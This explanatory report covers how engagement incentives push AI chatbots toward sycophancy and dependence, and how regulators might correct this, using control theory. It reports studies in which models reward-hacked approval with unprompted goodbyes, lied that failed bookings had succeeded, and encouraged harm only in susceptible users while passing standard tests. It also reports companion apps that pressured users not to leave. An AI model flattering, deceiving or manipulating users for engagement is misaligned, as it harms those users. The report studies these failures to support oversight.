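# Oversight and correction of commercial and engagement pressures in AI products

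## Commercial pressure, engagement and feedback: the basic ideas

Companies constantly adjust the chatbots and other AI products they offer to the public, and they decide which changes to keep partly by watching how people use the products. If a company earns more when people use its product more, the changes it keeps can drift towards flattery, dependence and overuse. Regulators, courts, standards bodies, auditors and academic researchers try to detect and counter this drift. Their work draws on law, psychology and control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system close to a desired state.

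Concern about engagement pressures predates chatbots. In September 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed, through the Wall Street Journal, that Facebook had repeatedly put user engagement ahead of other aims. A later Brookings essay, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, uses control theory to explain the affair. Facebook's recommendation system picked the posts that each user was most likely to engage with, and a system that maximises one objective does so at the expense of the others. Unlike a news feed, a chatbot writes the material itself, so tuning it to increase use changes what it tells each person.

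### How AI products earn money, and why use becomes a target

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, has more than a billion weekly users and earns money in all the common ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and usage fees from developers who build on its models. Only users on the free tier and the cheapest subscription, Go, see advertisements. Go cost $8 a month when OpenAI set out its advertising plan in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI began testing the advertisements, it explained that free users can turn them off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

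ChatGPT's ads reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within 200 days of their launch. That was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue at the time, according to 정 (2026) in *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파*, and by August 2026 businesses were bringing the company more money than consumers were. But the great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, as 李 points out in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎*, and advertising lets OpenAI earn money from them.

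These sources of income reward use in different ways. Most advertisers on ChatGPT pay by the click or bid for an outcome such as a sale, so each extra conversation gives the provider (the company that offers the product) another chance to earn. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use the product, so their long sessions earn the provider nothing directly and add to its computing costs. But the provider needs subscribers to renew, and those who have stopped opening the app are likely to cancel.

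Investors add to the commercial pressure because they pay for expected growth. The investors who spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* thought OpenAI's consumer business could be a hidden strength when the company goes public. OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers by then. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicts that going public will push OpenAI to keep developing its advertising system and earning more from it.

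An engagement metric is a measure of use, such as session length, return visits or messages sent, that a company tracks and often optimises. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the link between advertising and engagement as one reason for keeping its chatbot free of advertisements. It argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it markets the absence of advertisements against its rival OpenAI. Its own subscriptions also depend on return visits, though less directly.

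### How a company tunes a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how text continues. Further training turns it into a product with a recognisable manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

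Some of those signals come from human preference ratings, in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and paid raters vote for the ones they prefer. Others come from the public, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) catalogued the feedback tools of 32 AI products and explained that companies value them because users supply judgements cheaply, in large numbers, and from real situations. But a vote records only that someone preferred an answer, not why, so a thumbs-up for an accurate diagnosis looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for a compliment.

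Providers usually try a candidate version on live users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is evidence that the change caused it. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test gives strong evidence about whatever the company measures during the test, but no information about harms that nobody measured or that take a year to appear.

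Live tests are also slow. Engineers at Meta (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) report in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that each of their tests takes seven days to give a result, and that a typical experiment can settle only a handful of the comparisons their colleagues want. They therefore built a system that predicts the result beforehand. It uses a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and estimates whether the user will start a new session within six hours. The engineers run each candidate version on 4,832 fixed examples, score the answers, and combine the scores with a few other facts about the candidate. They then tested the system, without changing it further, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It never predicted a clear rise in engagement where the live test found a clear fall, or the reverse, whereas predictions from the classifier's raw score were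 wrong in this way 31 times.

Before users try new versions of a chatbot, Meta uses the engagement predictions to choose which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) and system prompts (a provider's standing instructions to a model) to test live. Li and colleagues warn against using the predictions to decide on a launch, and leave that decision to live experiments and human review.

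### Sycophancy and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it praises a ruinous business plan because the user is fond of it. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, so praising a sound plan does not count.

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025)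 reproduces, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions. It has since called that the wrong decision and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. This is one company's account of its own mistake, and its explanation of the cause was an early assessment. Its account of the launch decision is more reliable, because OpenAI is describing its own choice.

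Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or activities. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and still sees friends does not meet this definition, no matter how many messages they send. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of "emotional dependency", a term the company did not define. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anthropic accepts that an understanding assistant can improve a person's mood and life, but warns that training or business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit emotions for engagement or revenue.

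### Goodhart's law and the return visit

A company cannot directly observe whether a conversation benefited someone, so it uses a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for that benefit. Return visits are a natural choice. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This reasoning is often right for ordinary products, such as a good dictionary.

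The difficulty starts when the company chooses between versions by counting returns. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it is made a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this general form. Her essay *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the auditing of British universities, where she saw assessment endangering the work it assessed.

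Invented figures show how this can happen with a chatbot. Version A solves the problem of 80 users in every 100 at the first attempt. Half of those 80 come back the same day with something new, and 15 of the other 20 come back to try again, for a total of 55 returns. Version B solves the problem for only 60 users. Thirty of them come back with something new, and 30 of the other 40 come back to try again, for a total of 60 returns. A company that uses an A/B test to count returns will pick version B, the worse product, even if nobody there wants that outcome. The count includes satisfied and frustrated users alike, so a change that brings back more of either will pass.

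Li and colleagues concede that their six-hour label counts people who come back because the first answer failed them as well as those who come back because it helped. They state that engagement is not user welfare. The same gap between engagement and welfare affects companies' promises. In January 2026 OpenAI declared, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which covers one engagement metric but does not mention return visits.

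Engagement is not inherently harmful, and Goodhart's law does not imply that it is. A student who successfully learns French by practising with a chatbot every day can produce the same usage record as someone who uses it compulsively. A rule that penalised high use would penalise both. To distinguish between them, an overseer needs evidence beyond usage figures of what people gained and what they gave up.

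### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop is a cycle in which a change causes more of the same change. Engineers call this positive feedback, which in this sense does not mean praise. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone louder than before. The sound builds into a howl, which stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit.

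A thermostat, by contrast, turns the heating on when the room cools below the set temperature and off when the room is warm again. In this balancing loop, which engineers call negative feedback, a deviation from a target triggers a response that reduces it.

Thumbs-up data can create a reinforcing loop in a chatbot's training. Users reward agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable, and the next batch of ratings comes from conversations with the more agreeable model. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update covers roughly one turn of this loop, and only experiments that train models on engagement can show how far further turns would go. OpenAI acted as a balancing loop when it noticed a departure from its own principles and withdrew the update.

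### The parts of a control loop, and who supplies them

Every balancing loop needs the same few parts. In a thermostat system, the reference value, or target, is the temperature set on the dial, and the sensor is a thermometer. The thermostat compares the two to determine whether to run the boiler, which is the lever. There is also a delay, because radiators take time to warm a room.

Separate institutions hold these parts in the oversight of AI products. Suppose that after an update, a companion chatbot (a chatbot designed or used to sustain a personal relationship with its user) starts answering goodbyes with pleas to stay. Messages per user go up, and the provider keeps the update.

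| Part of the loop | In the companion-chatbot example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | A rule that pleas may follow at most 1 goodbye in 100 | Legislators and standards bodies; courts, when they interpret a general duty |
| Sensor | Testers pose as users, say goodbye 1,000 times and count 370 pleas | Auditors, researchers, the provider's own staff, users who complain |
| Comparison | 37 in 100 is far above the limit, so the provider has broken the rule | A regulator or a court |
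| Lever | An order to remove the behaviour, or a fine larger than the profit from it | A regulator or a court, with the provider's engineers doing the work |
| Delay | Nine months between the update and the corrected version | Every institution in the chain adds to it |

The testers in this example carry out an outside audit, with the same access as any user and no internal company data. After the correction, they must repeat the test to find out whether the order worked. They should also look beyond the original count, because Goodhart's law applies to overseers as much as to companies. A provider could reduce the measured rate to zero by removing every plea, but keep pressuring users by sending a wistful notification ten minutes after they leave.

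One agency could handle most of the oversight process. The Brookings essay proposes a federal council that would choose which measures companies must report, carry out audits and experiments, curb the risks it found, supervise the remedies and publish the lessons. The essay also distinguishes two problems that different parties need to correct. Direct control means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. Social control means making sure that what the operator wants is compatible with everyone else's interests. The GPT-4o update was a failure of direct control, since OpenAI's own principles discouraged sycophancy and the company had good reason to fix it. The imaginary companion app does what its provider hoped, so the correction has to come from outside the company.

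That difference affects how long a correction takes. OpenAI controlled every part of the loop. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. A regulator has to obtain evidence that the company already has, give the company a hearing and perhaps defend the decision in court, and the product keeps changing in the meantime.

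## How AI products come to reinforce harmful use

A chatbot can drift towards harm through a feedback loop, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Users respond to the chatbot's answers, the company counts those responses in a metric, and engineers use the metric to train or choose the next version. Users then respond to that version's changed behaviour.

This cycle reinforces harmful use only if users reward something that is bad for them, the metric records the reward but not the harm, and the company acts on the metric strongly enough to change the product. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Meta has published results from its live products, behavioural researchers have run experiments with volunteers, and computer scientists have trained small models on simulated users. None of this work followed one group of real users through the whole cycle and measured whether they were harmed.

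### What users reward

People often prefer an answer that takes their side, even when it serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But those answers also made them less willing to act for the good of others. A company that chose between the models using ratings, trust surveys or return visits could therefore have favoured the one that gave worse advice.

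Users' approval of a chatbot's answers is also correlated with continued use in a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed new users of Meta's AI chatbot, who can mark an answer with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who were going to stay anyway may have given more hearts.

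### What companies count

The six-hour return prediction for Meta's assistant is a metric of this kind. Li and colleagues checked it against 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments. They concede that engagement is not welfare, and warn that a system tuned towards this target can reward needlessly long interactions. A less obvious problem they describe is that a new version might help an underrepresented group of users but barely move the average. It could then be passed over for live testing, and none of the metrics they report would reveal the loss.

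Meta uses two other metrics, breadth and depth, for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the test group. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is total engagement per user, averaged over only those who used the product. An extra hour of chat could raise depth by the same amount whether the user enjoyed it or was trying to stop.

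### Training on approval and engagement in live products

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions from users. Users give a heart to only about 1 message in 1,000, so the team first built a classifier that predicts how likely an answer is to receive one. They then trained three versions of the model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts a weight of zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. In offline tests, their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

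The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also began to say goodbye for no reason. In one exchange, the user typed gibberish and the model repeatedly replied with farewells and good wishes. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Here it cut conversations short, so training on approval does not always lengthen use. Training on session length would presumably have produced a different problem.

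Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters. After each release, they collected conversations with the current version and asked trained raters which of two answers was more engaging. They trained a reward model (a program that scores answers) to imitate the raters, then used it to train the next version. To help choose training examples, they also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

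In one comparison, they trained two copies of the same model, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. What users wrote to the newest model was therefore more useful for raising engagement further than what they had written to older versions, which closes the cycle.

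The share of the characters' answers with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy answers became less common. Part of the extra engagement probably came from improvements to the product. The model became much better at following the instructions for its character, and on user traffic it wrongly refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests, down from more than 20%.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal ones, and the new version used far more emojis. In the live test, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The engineers revised the instructions for raters, changed the training data and capped the reward model's preference rate for a new version at 65%, and engagement recovered. They had built a balancing loop, but its target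 was engagement. Meta screens the characters separately for unsafe content, but a version that raised use by making people dependent, without breaking a content rule, would have looked like a success.

### What simulations add

Neither Meta study measured harm to users, and researchers could hardly train a live product to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and put it through repeated rounds of conversation, rating and retraining. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

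In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the failure. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

Realistically, not everyone would reward such answers, so the team repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users who did. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. To earn the most reward, the model had to encourage only the 2%, and it learned to tell the two groups apart. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In a further test without those hints, the model still found other cues.

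Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour the models had learned. Even when every simulated user was susceptible, the trained models often scored close to the original model, and when only 2% were susceptible, the difference disappeared. The test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, so an auditor would have had to pose as the kind of person the model had learned to exploit.

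Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. They mixed safety examples into the training data, which improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

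These experiments show that the incentive can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. The ratings came from language models following a script, and the trained models were small even for 2024. The team argues that the result should be taken seriously because similar ratings from a small minority of real users would be enough to produce such harm.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a different pressure, competition for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one of their methods, on the explanations too. The models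 had instructions to remain truthful throughout.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The table below compares gain and harm within the same trained model, using the method that included the audience's explanations. A score of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

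| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

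Deception rose in five of the six cases, though usually from a low rate. Llama's sales training added about 3 misleading pitches per 1,000, and Qwen's social media training added about 31 posts with disinformation per 1,000. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so engagement can rise without deception rising too. But after training, both models' posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often.

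El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms the gain in persuasion for one model in one setting, but it does not show that deception caused the gain or that real buyers would not punish the deception later.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, that many users of products already on the market say goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

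The team tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations in each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics, such as guilt, curiosity or pretended physical restraint, to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

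De Freitas and colleagues read this contrast as a sign that the companies' design aims matter. The contrast is suggestive, but one exception among six apps cannot establish the cause. Three of the apps carried advertising, including those with the highest and lowest rates among the other five, so advertising alone does not explain the pattern. The audit also cannot show whether a company trained its characters to plead, wrote the pleas into their instructions, or never noticed them.

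The researchers tested whether the pleas work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

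| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretended restraint ("you're not going") | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 47.9 |
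| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Replies that appealed to curiosity worked best, raising the average stay from 16 seconds to 98. De Freitas and colleagues report that the largest effect was up to 14 times the engagement, though this meant only a few extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered out of politeness. An engagement metric would have counted all of these messages as a gain.

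Participants reacted strongly against restraint and neediness. Curiosity, the most effective tactic, produced no significant increase on any of the four measures of backlash, which included willingness to criticise the app to others and the belief that its maker deserved to be sued. It therefore appeared to pose the least risk to the company. But participants were reacting to a single exchange with an imaginary app, and people who met the same tactic every night might come to resent it.

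### When users describe their use as addiction

Sending a few extra messages after a goodbye is far from dependence, but some users report more serious trouble. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. The posters described conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after attempts to stop, both standard components of behavioural addiction. Much of the appeal was that users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

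Shen and colleagues distinguish three patterns of harmful chatbot use. In escapist roleplay, people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In pseudosocial companionship, the chatbot stands in for a friend or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole, the user keeps asking one more question. The distinction matters for correction because a limit on romantic characters would not help someone who cannot stop asking questions. They also found that the remedies that helped differed by pattern. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to suit escapist roleplay better than the other two.

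Some of the pressure to stay came from the product around the model, where designers can add messages without training the model. In 2025, Character.ai warned users on its account deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared".

The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so the posts cannot show how common it is. The symptoms are self-reported, and critics dispute whether chatbot addiction is a valid diagnosis. The posts also cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the loneliness or anxiety that may have led someone to use it. They do show that some people want to use chatbots less and find it hard.

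### Do competition and reputation correct the problem?

One can reasonably argue that the market limits sycophancy by itself. Flattery irritates people, journalists write about it, and dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. Some of the evidence above fits this view. Users engaged less with Meta's emoji-heavy version 12, and people reacted badly to companion chatbots that acted needy. After one of the farewell experiments, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy and possessive.

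The strongest example is OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which followed public complaints and took less than a week. Most of the company's own checks had favoured the update before launch. It included a new reward signal from users' ratings, a better memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI has since seen cases in which memory makes sycophancy worse, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

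Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but the launch process did not yet include their work. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company based its decision on the A/B test, so users' preferences at this stage pushed it towards the mistake.

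OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave aphorisms praising hunger to someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the episode "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. OpenAI spent the weekend studying early use and feedback before it acted. The faulty version was in use for about five days, from the first release to the end of the rollback.

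Public reaction helped to correct a sycophantic product quickly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the change reached them within two days. Users could compare the new manner with the old one and post screenshots of the difference. OpenAI's written principles already condemned sycophancy, and the previous version was ready to restore. Neither of the company's accounts mentions customers leaving for a rival, so the episode is better evidence of pressure from reputation than from competition.

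A slower or narrower change would have none of these advantages. Meta's characters became more positive over 15 versions and more than a year, so users had no sudden change to notice. If a model flatters or encourages only the 2% of users who respond to it, the other 98% have nothing to complain about, and the 2% may be its most satisfied customers. Competition can also make models behave worse, as it did in most of El and Zou's simulations. The 11 models that affirmed users 50% more than humans did came from providers that already competed hard. Reputational pressure seems to curb sudden, embarrassing sycophancy but to leave much of the ordinary kind in place.

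To avoid relying on public complaints to prompt the next correction, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it trains on user feedback.

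## Gain, delay and stability: what control theory says about correction

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update about five days after releasing it, so the fault had little time to grow. A regulator may need months. Whether a late correction can still hold back a reinforcing loop depends on how fast the harm grows, how strongly the regulator responds to a given excess (the gain), and how old the regulator's information is when the response takes effect (the delay). Weak responses fail, but strong responses can also fail if they come late.

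### When a correcting loop can hold

Suppose that x is the number of goodbyes, out of every 100, that a companion chatbot answers with a plea to stay. Pleas keep people in the conversation, so the provider's tuning favours them and x grows by a fraction g in each period. A regulator sets a limit r and responds to any excess over it with gain k, but works from a reading that is d periods old:

x(t+1) = (1 + g)·x(t) − k·[x(t − d) − r]

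This equation is an illustration and does not model any real regulator. With a gain of 0.3, regulatory pressure removes 3 pleas in the next period for every 10 above the limit in the old reading.

Growth and correction cancel out at some level x*. With no delay, the distance between x and x* changes by a factor of 1 + g − k each period. It shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between g and 2 + g, or between 0.5 and 2.5 when g = 0.5. Below 0.5, the regulator removes less than growth adds. Above 2.5, each correction pushes x past x* and leaves it further away than before.

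A delay of one period makes each new value depend on the two before it. The distance from x* then behaves like a combination of λ₁ᵗ and λ₂ᵗ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the solutions of λ² − (1 + g)λ + k = 0. The distance shrinks to zero only if both solutions have magnitudes below 1. Their product is k, so k must be below 1, and it must still exceed g. For g = 0.5, the stable range of k shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.

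With a delay of two periods, the conditions are k > g and k² + (1 + g)k < 1. For g = 0.5, the gain k would have to be both above and below 0.5, so no gain works.

Čermák, in *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation*, restates a theorem that the mathematician S. A. Kuruklis published in 1994. Applied to this equation, it implies that for any delay of one period or more, a stable gain exists only if

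g < 1/d

In other words, the growth per period multiplied by the number of periods of delay must stay below 100%.

| Delay, in periods | Stable gains if g = 0.5 | Stable gains if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2 | none | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 3 | none | 0.1 to 0.41 |
| 9 | none | 0.1 to 0.116 |
| 10 | none | none |

If a period is a month, a regulator that takes nine months to act can barely contain growth of 10% a month, and only if it sets its gain with implausible precision. It can give itself more room by acting sooner or by slowing the growth. Cutting the growth rate g from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the longest tolerable delay from one period to nine.

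The same limit is easy to feel when balancing a stick by hand. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses an extendable pointer, balanced upright, to teach the effects of instability and delay. A shorter pointer falls faster, but the person's reaction time stays the same, so at some length balancing becomes impossible.

The condition g < 1/d applies to a regulator that responds only to a single old reading. A regulator that forecast the present from past readings would tolerate longer delays. Engineers sometimes forecast by extrapolating the recent trend, but *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), warns that this also amplifies measurement errors. It cites a survey of controllers for more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China, in which only about 4% used this kind of prediction. Measurements of flattery or dependence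 are presumably much noisier than measurements of steam, so extrapolating from them would be less reliable.

### Overshoot and oscillation

The table below shows what two regulators achieve with a delay of one period, growth of 10% and a limit of 10. In both cases x is 20 at the start and in the period before.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
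| Gain 0.3 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Gain 0.9 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 10.1 |

The stronger regulator cuts x to 13 at once. But in the next period it still acts on the reading of 20, so it makes the full cut again and overshoots, driving x far below the limit. Low readings then arrive, the regulator eases off too much, and x climbs back to 18.2. These oscillations shrink by only about 5% a period. With a gain of 1.1, which is outside the stable range, they grow, and x reaches 24 in the sixth period.

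The equation exaggerates the rebound, because a reading below the limit makes the correction negative and adds pleas. A real regulator would stop acting, and x would recover more slowly. Overshoot would still do harm, because a provider that strips all warmth from a chatbot to avoid a fine may make it worse for people who were using it happily.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, finds a similar trade-off in a model where the regulated parties respond to enforcement. Each of them chooses whether to conform or defy. Defiance brings a net advantage a, and an institution punishes it at cost C. The probability of punishment depends on the share of defiers some time ago. Without delay, the share settles at the level x* where the expected punishment equals the advantage. It starts to oscillate once the delay exceeds

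Δc = π / [2·k·a·x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)]

Here k is the sharpness of the response, or how abruptly the probability of punishment rises around a threshold. Other things being equal, an institution that responds twice as sharply can tolerate only half the delay. Itkin also proves that the oscillations stay bounded, whereas those in the linear illustration can grow without limit.

Itkin then simulated 240 actors on a network and labelled a run as runaway if the share of defiers rose above 40% at any point in its second half. When the actors learned from past punishments, the share of runaway runs rose from 10% with no delay to 72% with a delay of 30 steps. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, a sharper response raised that share from 16% to 64%. When the actors had no memory and reacted only to the current level of alarm, every run was stable without delay, but 96% were runaway once the delay reached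 eight steps. No runs were runaway when the actors ignored the alarm.

In this model, delay does the most damage when the regulated parties quickly exploit lulls in enforcement. A provider that loosened controls on its product during each lull would resemble the memoryless actors. Itkin did not model companies specifically, and the results come from mathematics and simulation rather than regulators' records.

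### The excess that remains

Even a stable loop may settle above the limit. In the illustration, x stops changing when growth equals correction, so g·x* = k·(x* − r), which gives

x* = k·r / (k − g)

With g = 0.1, k = 0.3 and r = 10, x settles at 15. There, growth adds 1.5 pleas per period and the regulator, seeing an excess of 5, removes 1.5. The regulator must push back constantly because the pressure to grow never stops, and it pushes back only when it sees an excess, so some excess always remains.

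A higher gain reduces the excess. With k = 0.9, x settles at 11.25. But delay limits how high the gain can go. At a delay of nine periods, the largest stable gain is about 0.116. A regulator could then keep the loop stable, but x would settle no lower than 73, more than seven times the limit.

Åström and Murray show the same trade-off in a type of industrial process that, unlike the chatbot, would settle by itself. The controller has to move the output to a new target. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave the output 50%, 33% and 17% short of the target, with more oscillation as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

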